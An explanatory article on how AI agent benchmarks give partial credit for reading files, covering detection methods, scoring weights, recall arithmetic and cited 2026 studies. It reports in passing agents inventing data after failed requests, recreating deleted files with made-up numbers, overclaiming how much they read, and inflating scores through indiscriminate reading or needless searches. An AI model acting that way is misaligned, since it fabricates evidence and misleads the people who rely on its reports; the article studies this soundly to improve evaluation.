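# Credit for reading files in AI agent benchmarks, and how to tell attention from indiscriminate reading

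## What does it mean to give an agent credit for reading?

Reading credit is the part of a benchmark score that an AI agent earns because evidence the task depends on appeared in the record of its run, usually because the agent opened the right file. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Awarding reading credit is sensible because agents often fail long tasks, and one that found the right documents before going wrong has arguably got further than one that never found them. But an agent can open forty files in a second, so opening the right one is a small achievement.

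### A run, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages what it sees. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) warns that frameworks use the same words differently. An evaluation harness is the separate infrastructure that sets the tasks and records and scores the runs.

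Suppose a small firm keeps forty text files in a folder, and the owner asks an agent for the last day the firm can give notice to leave its warehouse. The harness sends the model a description of its role and tools, followed by the question. The model replies with a short comment and a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness, in this case to list the folder. The harness runs the command and adds the forty file names to the model's next input. The model then calls a tool to read the lease, which ends on 31 December 2027 and requires the tenant to give three months' notice. Next it reads a letter from March, in which the landlord and tenant agree to extend the notice period to six months. The model answers "30 June 2027" and makes no further tool call, so the harness ends the run.

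The transcript records all of this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task: the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Researchers can see the reasoning only for some models and set-ups (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*), so it is the least dependable part of the record.

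The transcript can also differ from what the model can see. A model produces each reply from the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. Every file the agent opens takes up space in that window. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* gives its size as a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A long run can still fill it, and the harness may then replace earlier text with a summary or clear out old tool results. By the time the model writes its answer, the transcript may contain a lease that the model can no longer see. The model can lose access to its own reasoning even sooner. In the agents that the UK AI Security Institute studied, the harness fed earlier messages back to the model at each step but left out its earlier reasoning.

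After the run, a grader scores it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. A grader can be a few lines of code, another language model or a person. For the warehouse question, code that checks whether the answer contains "30 June 2027" would be enough.

### Outcome, process and partial credit

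An outcome score gives points for the final answer, file or state, however the agent reached it. A process score gives points for what the agent did along the way, which the grader has to find in the transcript.

Anthropic advises engineers to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took. Agents often find valid routes that the designer did not foresee, and a grader that requires particular tool calls in a particular order will penalize them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue for examining the path as well. A pass mark does not show how the agent succeeded, so a successful bug fix may reflect an understanding of the code or a patch copied from the project's history. In the warehouse folder, an agent that found "30 June" in somebody's old calendar note would get the same mark as one that worked it out from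 the lease and the letter. Kirgis and colleagues want people to study transcripts alongside the scores, which Anthropic also recommends. Neither position requires awarding points for each step.

Partial credit is a separate choice about how finely to divide the mark. The case for it is strongest where agents mostly fail, because if most attempts score zero, designers cannot tell which of two failing agents came closer or whether a new version has improved. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a set of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each. It no longer relies on pass-or-fail marking alone, because that gives the same score to an agent that made no meaningful progress and to one that did most of the work but missed a final check. The best agent in its June 2026 tests completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench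 2.0* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues, reports a similar gap. On thirty tasks in which agents had to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples, scores averaged 0.221 under pass-or-fail marking and 0.653 with partial credit. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, resolved only 37 of the benchmark's 77 tasks.

The usual calculation is a weighted average. In the first *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the grader scores each subtask between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by that subtask's weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. For a task with three subtasks, scored $a$, $b$ and $c$ and weighted $u$, $v$ and $w$, the total comes to

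$$\frac{ua + vb + wc}{u + v + w}.$$

Suppose the warehouse grader scores only the answer, with weight 1 for the lease's end date, 1 for the notice period and 2 for the deadline. An agent that gets the end date right but wrongly gives three months as the notice period and 30 September as the deadline scores 1/4. Suppose the designer then replaces the first two items with "the text of the lease appears in the transcript" and "the text of the March letter appears in the transcript". If the agent opened both files, the same wrong answer now scores 2/4, and the extra quarter is reading credit.

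A designer doesn't have to make that replacement. *OSWorld 2.0* gives partial credit without giving any for reading, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task to grade the state in which the agent leaves the computer. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes other benchmarks that score subgoals people specified by hand or key states that an agent reaches while using the web. But a question with a one-line answer leaves almost no final state to divide into checkpoints, so the transcript becomes the obvious place to look for progress. Anthropic's guide includes an invented grader for a security fix that runs ordinary software tests and also requires the agent to have called a file-reading tool on the login code. Some published benchmarks award points for events of this kind.

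### From exposure to reporting

The required evidence for the warehouse question is two facts, the end date in the lease and the six-month period in the letter. The fact in the letter reaches the owner as part of a correct answer through four steps: exposure, noticing, use and reporting. A run can stop at any of them.

**Exposure** means that the required evidence has appeared in text shown to the model, whether or not the model used it. An agent that opens the lease but never opens the letter lacks this exposure and answers 30 September. An observer can check exposure almost directly by searching the tool results for the required sentence. Checking only the names of the files the agent opened is less reliable. If a harness cuts files off after a hundred lines and the six-month clause is on line 140, the agent can open the right file without the clause ever reaching the model. *Delivered,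 Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tracks what coding agents do with notes supplied by a memory system. It records each exposure as full, clipped or unknown, where "clipped" means that only the beginning of the text reached the model.

**Noticing** means that the agent recognises that the evidence matters, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the agent opens all forty files, never mentions the letter and answers 30 September. The most likely explanation is that it didn't notice the letter, but its silence is weak evidence because some models write very little. One of the nine models whose transcripts the UK AI Security Institute analysed left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty.

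A mention can also mislead. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. In one run, the agent had to message some friends, and the help text listed a command called "solution" among the available apps. The agent copied out all eleven names, including "solution", and went straight on to the phone app. The researchers' judge, a language model, classed this as acknowledgement without investigation. By a stricter standard, it hardly counts as noticing, since copying a word from a list does not show that the agent saw any significance in it.

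**Use** means that the evidence changed what the agent did or concluded. An agent might write "the March letter extends the notice period", subtract three months anyway and answer 30 September. It noticed the evidence but didn't use it, and an observer can be fairly confident of this because the answer contradicts the evidence. It is harder to establish that an agent did use the evidence. The letter changed the answer only if the answer would have been different without it, and a single transcript shows only the run that took place. If an agent had already found 30 June in the calendar note and then opened the letter, its transcript would be fully consistent with having used the letter.

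Xu and colleagues compare each piece of delivered text with everything the agent could already see, since an action that matches the text may have an earlier source. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, are stricter about what counts as support. In their example of an agent handling refunds, reading that one charge was $49.99 does not establish the amount of a different charge, even if the two amounts are equal. They acknowledge that their method cannot show what the model internally relied on, because the tool results show only what information was available and the transcript shows only what the agent did.

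**Reporting** means that the agent states the evidence, or what follows from it, in its final output, so an observer can check for it by reading that output alone. An agent could work out 30 June, write a reminder into the firm's calendar file and tell the owner only that it has set a reminder. It has then used the letter without reporting anything from it, and its mark will depend on whether the grader looks at the calendar or the message. When an agent does report a fact, the observer must again infer where it came from, as in the example of the old calendar note.

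An observer can therefore check the two ends of the chain by searching text, but the middle requires judgement or further experiments. Designers have a practical reason to award process points for exposure, because the check is easy and gives the same result every time. However, this shortcut can reward agents that see the evidence but don't use it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a study of agents carrying out simulated scientific investigations, found that they usually encountered the evidence that would separate one diagnosis from another, and often failed to act on it.

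### Attention and scoring artifacts

Designers would like to reward attention in the middle of the chain. Attention here has its everyday sense of picking out what matters and acting on it. In machine learning, the word also refers to attention weights, which are numbers inside a neural network that set how strongly one piece of text affects the processing of another. The behavioural definition doesn't involve those weights. It also doesn't require the agent to open few files. An agent that opens forty files and bases its answer on the two that matter has paid attention, and so has one that picked out the same two from the list of file names.

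A scoring artifact is a difference in scores caused by the scoring rule rather than by the ability being measured. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. After researchers fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Some of that gain came from the harness and is not a scoring artifact, but the part that came from fixing the rounding fault does not reflect any change in the model's ability to reproduce research.

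A consistent measure can still produce artifacts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates a measure's reliability, its agreement with itself under the same conditions, from its construct validity, its agreement with the thing it is supposed to measure. A program that searches a transcript for the text of the March letter is as reliable as a measure can be, but it may not be a valid measure of attention. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), one sign of validity is that a score does not vary with things conceptually unrelated to its target. For attention, the obvious thing to check is reading volume, the amount an agent reads, although the two cannot be wholly unrelated, because an agent that opens nothing has nothing to attend to.

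When a benchmark gives points for opening files, a score meant to measure attention may partly measure how much the agent read. An agent that opens all forty files gets every one of these points even if it doesn't notice the letter, while one that opens only the files it judges relevant can lose a point and still give the right answer.

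## How do benchmarks detect reading and award points for it?

To give points for reading, a grader needs a test of whether the agent read the file. The simplest test checks whether the file's path or web address appears anywhere in the transcript. Stricter tests require the transcript to contain a tool call that opened the file, a line of text that occurs in no other file, or every line the task depends on. A designer can also ask a language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent read the file.

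These tests give different results even in ordinary cases. The table applies the four mechanical tests to the March letter in the warehouse folder, assuming the task requires only the six-month clause on line 140.

| What the agent does | Path in transcript | Call that opens the file | One unique line in tool output | Every required line in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the folder and never opens the letter | Yes | No | No | No |
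| Opens the letter, but the harness cuts it off at line 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searches all forty files for "six months" and sees the one matching line | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without listing the folder, runs a script over it that prints only "longest notice period: 6" | No | No | No | No |

In the last row the agent has the fact it needs, and all four tests come out negative.

### Paths and opening calls

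TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, divides each task into checkpoints and gives partial credit for the ones an agent passes. Milsom's 2025 dissertation, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, extends the benchmark to finance. It reports that some of TheAgentCompany's graders gave credit for a keyword in the transcript, and warns that an agent can then earn points for merely mentioning a location.

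A file's path can appear in a transcript even if the agent never read the file, because folder listings and the task's own instructions can contain it. On the web, search results contain the addresses of many pages the agent never visits, and failed requests leave addresses in the transcript too. When Milsom ran an agent on twelve of the original finance tasks, it repeatedly requested addresses that did not exist or that required a login, and got error messages and login pages instead of files. In some runs it then made up the data. A benchmark that searches the transcript for the right address could give such a run a reading point for a file whose contents the agent invented.

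The path test also misses real reading. An agent working at a command line can move into a folder and open a file by its short name, or open every spreadsheet at once with a wildcard. Milsom's own graders require more than a mention, but they still rely on matching patterns in the agent's recorded actions. In a task about a client's year-end tax, the grader uses this method to look for evidence that the agent accessed the income, gains and dividends files in the right client's folder. Milsom also put copies of the files in the agent's local workspace, so an agent may read the right data without producing the expected path.

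Checking for a call that opened the file excludes folder listings and instructions. Anthropic's hypothetical grader does this by requiring a call to a file-reading tool on the login code. This kind of check still counts a call that returned an error, an empty result or only the top of the file. It also misses many reads, because an agent with a command line can print a file, search it or load it in a script without using the official reading tool.

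Widening the test to any program that opens the file creates the opposite mistake, which is giving credit for files the model never saw. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Terra had to review a payments service before its release. The agent compiled all 221 source files, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and text from only 136 of the files reached it.

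### Lines in the tool output

Smyth and colleagues avoid both mistakes by searching the tools' output and ignoring the commands. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, tests whether agents tell the truth about how much they have read. They ran twelve models on its five review tasks, which have 100 to 519 files each. The benchmark measures reading to check the agent's final report and awards no points for it.

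Before any run, the researchers collect every non-empty line in the files, convert it to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and keep the lines that occur in only one file. A file counts as *touched* once one of its unique lines appears in a tool result that the model could see, whether from a reading tool, a search or a bulk command. A path or a command alone never counts. The researchers exclude files with no unique line from the measurement.

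Counting a file as touched after one line is a very low bar, because a single search across a folder can return one matching line from each of dozens of files. Smyth and colleagues therefore also record *lines read*, the share of all unique lines that appeared in tool results. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 files in a collection of mathematical proofs while reading 57% of their lines. Claude Opus 5 touched 87 files in the same collection, but it read only 74 of them line by line and checked the headers of the other 13.

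The low threshold suits the benchmark's purpose. Smyth and colleagues want to catch agents that claim to have read files they never opened, and a threshold that errs in the agent's favour makes a false accusation less likely. If a designer used the same threshold to award points, that leniency would give an agent full credit for a file on the basis of one search result.

OverclaimBench applies a much stricter test to the evidence that matters most. Each task contains between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response is switched off. For each defect, OverclaimBench registers every line a reviewer needs to identify it, and these lines may come from several files. A defect counts as *read* only when every registered line has appeared whole within a single tool result, though different lines can appear in different results.

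This test depends on the quality of the list of lines, so Smyth and colleagues checked the list in three ways. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report the defect. It had to stop reporting the defect once the researchers fixed it. If a defect spanned several files, the model also had to not report it whenever the researchers withheld any of those files. These checks show that every file on the list is necessary, but not that every line is, so an unnecessary line could make the test too strict.

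Because the test requires whole lines, a script can also make it miss lines the agent has used, by printing only part of a line or a result computed from it, as in the last row of the table. The test can overcount too, because it still counts a line that has dropped out of the model's context window. The researchers limited this problem by choosing tasks small enough to fit, the largest of which would fill 76% of the smallest window among the proprietary models. An agent that sees every line may still not use them all. Agents' reports omitted about one in six of the defects they had read.

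A grader that searches only the main transcript can miss files read by subagents. A subagent is a second agent to which the main one hands part of the work, and some harnesses store its record separately. In OverclaimBench, where the instructions neither required nor prohibited delegation, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74. Smyth and colleagues collect the subagents' records and treat their reading as the main agent's, counting each file once.

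That is fair to an agent that delegates, but it means exposure no longer guarantees that the model writing the answer has seen the text. The subagent may have seen the six-month clause and left it out of its summary. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring subagents instead of prohibiting them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%.

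### A model as the judge

A language model can answer questions that a text search cannot, such as whether an agent compared several candidates before choosing one. It can also take the agent's word for things. The method in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* guards against this by restricting what counts as evidence. One model writes a checklist for each task, working from the instructions and the benchmark's own tests, before it has seen any run. A second model goes through the transcript and marks each item yes, no or abstain. It may rely only on displayed tool output and file contents, so an agent's statement that it has read the March letter earns nothing. To abstain is to find that the transcript does not contain enough evidence to decide. The score leaves abstentions out:

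$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{items marked yes}}{\text{items marked yes} + \text{items marked no}}.$$

A run with five yeses, one no and three abstentions scores 5/6, because abstentions are not counted. The researchers separately report the share of items the judge could decide, since a high score may be based on very few.

An agent needs more than exposure to earn these points, because the items describe what the task asked for. In one task, an agent had to package some Python code and serve it from a local package index. It got the package's name, version, import and function right but never built the package or started the server, and scored 4/6. Four runs in which the agent did nothing of substance scored zero.

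To test whether the judge relied on the evidence, the researchers took 218 items it had marked yes, replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value, and had it mark them again. It changed 78.1% of its verdicts to no or abstain. It still answered yes on the rest, a considerable rate of false credit for a method built around evidence. Treating tool output as proof is also risky, because an agent can use a command to print any text. The researchers warn that an agent trained to maximise the score might learn to fabricate tool output, and they advise against using the score for training without a separate study.

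The method misses work that the transcript does not show. If an agent saves a correct file without printing it, the judge may have nothing to mark. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs received the same score.

A judge can also miss evidence because it doesn't read the whole transcript. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan et al., 2026) tests agents on 400 everyday computer tasks and uses an agent built on GPT-5.4 as the judge. When a transcript is very long, the judge starts from a version with the middle cut out. It may open a specific part of the full record if it suspects something is missing, but its instructions forbid it to read every part, because that would exceed its token budget. The judge can therefore overlook a file the agent opened halfway through a long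 run.

The instructions also allow the opposite error, because the judge can accept a screenshot based on its file name and the surrounding text, without looking at it, unless the item depends on what the picture shows. In a check on 50 runs, the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the majority of three human experts 92% of the time. Its scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.71, so they account for only about half of the variation in the human scores. Credit for reading or exploring is part of those scores, so the weaker of the two results is the one that applies to it.

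### Scoring rules and their weights

Milsom's benchmark uses the simplest form of reading credit, a point for accessing the right files. In a task that asks for a client's net worth, the agent earns one point for reading the asset and liability files, one for the correct totals, and two for saving a one-line result in the right place and format. The tax task also gives one of its four points for accessing the three source files. On either task, an agent that opened the right files and got everything else wrong would score 1/4.

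Milsom softens this rule with what the dissertation calls "make-good" credit. If the final file is correct, the grader awards the reading point even when the expected path is missing from the transcript. It is reasonable to infer that the agent read the financial records, because they are synthetic and it could hardly produce the right totals without having seen them. Where make-good credit applies, every run with a correct final file gets the reading point, so the point can only help distinguish between failed runs.

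One version of the score in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* includes a similar correction. If the run passes the benchmark's official tests, a script sets every item those tests cover to yes. The tests cover 82.3% of the items. If the run fails, the script keeps the judge's verdicts and adds one item marked no, so a failed run with nine yeses out of nine scores 9/10.

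Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, give reading a fixed weight that does not depend on the result. They place an agent in a simulated company, where it has to work out from an employee's mail, chats and files which tasks are outstanding, and then carry them out. For 57 of the 120 tasks, nearly all of which involve documents, the execution score is

$$0.5C + 0.2D + 0.2E + 0.1A.$$

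Here $C$ is the coverage of the required facts in the text the agent delivered, $D$ is completion, and $A$ is answer status, which takes account of whether the agent recorded the task as done, blocked or otherwise unfinished. The reading credit is $E$, the share of outcome-relevant records that the agent read, according to the tool trace. If an agent reads three of four such records, this term adds 0.15 to its score, regardless of how much it uses them.

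The agent does have to find the task first, since a task missing from its list scores zero. A listed task is matched only if the agent cites the message or other record that made the request. The evidence term, unlike discovery, doesn't require the agent to pick out the right records, only to read them.

One failed run may have earned all its points from the evidence term. GPT-6.1 Sol had to summarise a ledger of risks, but it stopped to ask for more material and scored 0.2. A run with full marks for evidence and none for anything else would also score 0.2, although other combinations of marks could give the same total. The ledger tasks were feasible, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.0 in all nine of its attempts at them.

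The other 63 tasks are pass-or-fail and give no credit for reading, so evidence can add at most 57 × 0.2 / 120, or 0.095, to the average over all 120 tasks. That is small compared with the range of scores across the 17 models tested, 0.234 to 0.698, but larger than all but one of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Reading credit could change the order of two models only if the difference in their credit for reading needed records was larger than the difference in the rest of their scores.

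One task in Chen and colleagues' UniClawBench asks the agent to choose five Library of Congress records that have clear rights statements and images that are actually available. The judge's rubric gives 30% for a correct result, 25% for evidence in the saved files, 20% for the breadth of exploration and the handling of candidates, 15% for avoiding traps, and 10% for clarity and reproducibility. To earn the 20%, the agent must examine enough candidates or sources and document why it rejected the alternatives, so opening many records without recording any reasons would not be enough.

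Exploration counts for more here than its weight suggests. The pass mark is 0.9, so an agent that earned every other point but no points for exploration would fail with 0.8. The rubric also caps the total score at 0.55 if evidence of exploration is missing and the agent could have guessed the result, and at 0.40 if the agent just took the first five search hits.

In a run that the researchers describe in full, the agent fetched one page of 25 results and accepted records in order until five had passed its checks. The judge marked this as an apparent breach of the instruction not to take the first five results, but still gave a score of 0.65, well above the 0.40 ceiling. After a simulated user asked it to check its choices against the official records, the agent rebuilt its selection, documented its reasons for seven exclusions, and scored 0.96.

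## Why can credit for reading favour agents that read broadly?

Reading credit usually depends on recall, the share of the required evidence that an agent read. Opening another file can raise recall but cannot lower it, so an agent that opens every file earns full reading credit regardless of what it does with them.

The problem is much older than AI agents. Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, note that anyone can reach 100% recall by examining the whole database, but this "defeats the purpose of a retrieval system". Search evaluations therefore also measure precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, which usually falls as a system returns more. NIST's *Unranked Recall/Precision*, a teaching slide from the US standards institute, rules out using recall alone because nothing then controls how many documents the system returns. *ContextBench*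 (2026), which compares what coding agents retrieve with passages that people have verified, treats high recall with low precision as a fault and calls it over-retrieval. A plain reading point leaves out precision, so an agent that opens all forty files in the warehouse folder loses no points for the 38 it did not need.

### What another file is worth

Suppose a folder holds $N$ files, the task requires $g$ of them, and an agent opens $k$ files at random. Each required file has a $k/N$ chance of being opened, so the agent's expected recall is also $k/N$. An agent that opens a fifth of the folder can therefore expect a fifth of the reading credit, even when choosing files at random.

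It does much better if the grader awards the whole point for any one of the required files. To miss the point, the agent would have to pick all $k$ files from the $N-g$ that the task does not require. Its chance of earning the point is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-g}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ files from $N$. With 100 files, ten of them required, an agent that opens twenty at random has a 0.905 chance. Seven files are enough to make its chance better than even.

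A designer might respond by awarding the point only to agents that open all ten. The table shows the credit each rule gives an agent that opens files at random from the same 100.

| Files opened at random | Expected share of required files | Chance of opening at least one | Chance of opening all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.670 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.905 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.0006 |
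| 90 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stricter rule stops agents from earning the point by sampling a few files, but it makes opening everything more attractive. An agent that skips ten files at random loses the point two times out of three. A careful agent that finds nine of the ten required files gets nothing, while one that opens the whole folder always earns the point.

Real agents choose better than a random reader, at least at first. Buckland and Gey plot recall against the number of documents retrieved for several imaginary searchers. A perfect searcher finds every relevant document before any irrelevant one, a perverse one retrieves all the irrelevant documents first, and a random one follows a straight line between them. All three end at the same point, because each has full recall once it has retrieved everything. In the 100-file folder, a perfect selector leads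 a random reader by 90 percentage points after ten files and by 50 after fifty, but has no lead after a hundred. The more of the folder agents read, the less their recall shows how well they choose.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has 100 files and ten required facts, each in its own file. The score is 0.8 times the share of required facts that the agent used, plus 0.2 times the share of required files that it opened. A broad reader opens all 100 files and uses five of the required facts. A selective reader opens six files, four of them required. It uses the four facts from those required files and two more that the prompt supplied.

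| | Broad reader | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 100 | 6 |
| Required files opened | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Facts used | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Points for use | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Points for reading | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The selective reader used more of the facts but scored lower than the broad reader. Half of the broad reader's reading credit, 0.10, came from files whose facts it never used.

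The selective reader also lost points for not reading things it already knew. Opening the two files containing the facts in the prompt would have taught it nothing, but would have raised its score by 0.04 to 0.60, level with the broad reader. Opening the other 94 files in the folder would have raised it to 0.68. As long as the extra reading doesn't worsen an agent's work, opening another file can raise its score but not lower it.

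The weight of 0.2 is realistic. AutoBuddy gives the same weight to reading relevant records, and Chen and colleagues give it to documented exploration in their UniClawBench rubric.

### When the ranking reverses

Write $w$ for the weight on reading, $u$ for the share of the facts an agent used and $r$ for the share of the required files it opened. Its score is

$$(1-w)u + wr.$$

Let the subscripts $b$ and $s$ stand for the broad and the selective reader, and suppose the selective reader used more, so that $u_s > u_b$. The broad reader still scores higher when

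$$u_s - u_b < \frac{w}{1-w}\,(r_b - r_s).$$

In the example, $w/(1-w)$ is 1/4 and the readers' recall differs by 0.6, so the broad reader wins if it is less than 0.15 behind in use. It is 0.10 behind. If the selective reader had used seven facts, it would have been 0.20 ahead in use and won by 0.64 to 0.60. With its actual score for use, the selective reader would win at any weight below 1/7, or about 0.14.

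Recall can differ by at most 1, so the ranking can reverse only if the gap in use is smaller than $w/(1-w)$. That limit is about 0.05 for a weight of 0.05, and 0.25 for a weight of 0.2. At a weight of 0.5 the limit is 1, so an agent can be far behind in use and still rank higher. A small weight on reading can therefore change the order of two agents only if they are close in use, but neighbours in a ranking often are. Because the score is a weighted sum, the same inequality applies to averages over a benchmark if every task uses the same weight. If all the agents open the same share of the required files, they get equal credit for reading, so it cannot affect their order.

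The condition is harder to meet when an agent can get facts only by opening the files that contain them. The selective reader must then have opened at least as many required files as the facts it used, so $r_s$ is at least $u_s$, and its disadvantage in recall is at most $1-u_s$. With $w = 0.2$, if the selective reader used six of the ten facts, the broad reader would have to be less than 0.10 behind, so using five facts would at best bring it level. A selective reader that used all ten facts could not score below the broad reader. These limits do not apply to agents that get some of their facts elsewhere.

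An agent trained on such a score can learn to read more broadly. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes a method for training small models on questions whose answers depend on several documents. Half of the reward is for the answer and half for covering the required evidence. On one set of questions, adding the evidence reward raised the average number of searches from 2.86 to 3.05 and lowered precision from 14.6% to 13.7%. Both changes are in the direction expected from the arithmetic, but they are small, and the extra searches may have been worthwhile, since this reward beat two earlier retrieval rewards on most benchmarks.

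*SIGHT* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 when the correct answer appears in the evidence that the agent has extracted from its search results, even if the final answer is wrong. The agent must pick out evidence to earn this reward, not just be exposed to it. But *SIGHT* also adds 0.1 for searching at all, as long as the answer is at least partly right, so an agent that already knows the answer can collect this bonus with a needless search. *Search-G1* (2026) warns that a correct final answer does not show whether the agent relied on what it found or searched needlessly.

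### A read-based score that failed

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found several ways a record of what an agent read can misrepresent what it knows. They studied agents that change many files of a program, where an edit in one file is correct only if it agrees with facts in others, such as the new name of a function. An agent can know such a fact because the text is in its recent context, or because the model learned it in training. Knowledge from training, called parametric knowledge, leaves no trace in a log of what the agent opened.

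The researchers wanted to know how many required facts an agent lacked when it made an edit. Nobody can observe this directly in old transcripts, so they built a substitute measure. For each file the agent edited, they listed the files it imports code from and the files that import code from it. They then calculated what share of these the agent had read during its most recent tool events, trying windows of between 4 and 128 events. They used the result as a diagnostic and awarded no points for it, but it relies on the same assumption as reading credit, that an agent's reading shows what information it had.

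Their Proposition 1 states how far such a measure must be wrong. Divide the set $C$ of required facts into $R$, which the agent read, $P$, which it knew from training, and $U$, which it lacked. A measure that detects only reading counts everything outside $R$ as missing, so the set it reports is

$$C \setminus R = U \cup P.$$

Only the facts in $U$ are actually missing. Since every fact belongs to exactly one of the three sets, the measure overstates the number of missing facts by the number of facts in $P$.

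Mohammadi and colleagues checked the result in a simulator. They took edits requiring two to six facts and ran every possible assignment of those facts to the three sets, which gave $3^2 + 3^3 + 3^4 + 3^5 + 3^6 = 1{,}089$ runs. The overstatement matched the proposition in every run, averaging 1.84 facts with a maximum of six. In 124 runs the agent had every fact it needed, but the measure reported missing facts in 119 of them, all except the five where the agent had obtained every fact by reading. The average does not estimate how much real models know, because the enumeration weights the three sets equally. The researchers present this as a result about measuring instruments, not as an experiment on agents.

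The same reasoning applies to facts in the prompt if the log records only reads. The selective reader in the worked example lacked four of the ten facts, but someone going by its reading record would think it lacked six, because two of the facts it had were in the prompt. It also lost 0.04 for those two facts.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested for this effect in real agents by giving them the facts directly. The coding agent Claude Code completed a difficult migration in one of six runs with only a task description, and in two of six when the prompt also named ten files to change and described the changes. The correlation between its read-based score and success went from +0.866 to −0.828. For another coding agent, Codex, the correlation fell less, from +0.866 to +0.500, apparently because Codex kept inspecting the files that the prompt named. Some groups had only one or two successes, so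 a single run can change these figures greatly and only their direction means much. They fit the explanation that reading no longer indicates progress when the agent already has the information it would have read.

The score also failed to distinguish successful runs from failed ones on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. When the researchers compared successful and failed runs among 122 usable transcripts in which the agent made several edits, the failed run was about as likely as the successful one to have the higher read-based score. Models may already know these popular projects from training, which would make reading less important. The import links may also have failed to identify the right files. In the researchers' own test tasks, where they knew which facts each edit depended on, the links found only 40% of the true dependencies.

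These failures all penalise agents that read little. Others gave credit for reading that supplied no information. In one set of tasks, the agent had to write eight numbers into a program, and each number appeared only in its own file. The researchers deleted all eight files to test how much the work depended on each fact. Some agents recreated the files with invented numbers and continued. The read-based score counted these files as evidence the agent had obtained and returned a perfect 1.000, although none of the required facts was available. When the researchers excluded files that the agent had written itself, the score for the same condition was 0.000.

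A benchmark that awards a point when the right path appears, or when an agent opens a file at that path, could make the same mistake. The test from Smyth and colleagues should be much less prone to it, because it checks for lines that the researchers recorded before the run. A file with an invented number would not contain the required line.

Agents also read more when there was less to find. As Mohammadi and colleagues removed more of the facts, reads of a withheld file rose from 5.5 to 10 and then to 13. An agent that cannot find what it needs keeps looking, so logged reads increase as the information they are supposed to indicate disappears. A recall score that counts each file once would not rise with these repeated reads, but a score based on the number of reads would. The researchers had earlier reported that their score could distinguish runs on a lean program from runs on one padded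 with irrelevant text, while counts of activity could not, but they withdrew that claim after a larger experiment.

### Where the argument fails

The derivation assumes that an agent can open everything, that doing so has no downside for the agent, and that the task does not call for it. On some benchmarks, at least one of these assumptions is false.

**The collection can be too large to read.** BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), its official protocol measures answer accuracy and evidence recall, the share of the annotated evidence documents that the agent retrieved during its run. Evidence recall measures exposure, but no agent can get a perfect score by reading everything. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search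 Agents*, ran six agents on the benchmark with the same tools. One of them, Kimi K2.6, retrieved an average of 60.5 different documents per question. Its expected recall would have been 0.06% if it had picked them at random, but it retrieved 78.2% of the gold documents, which are those sufficient to give the answer.

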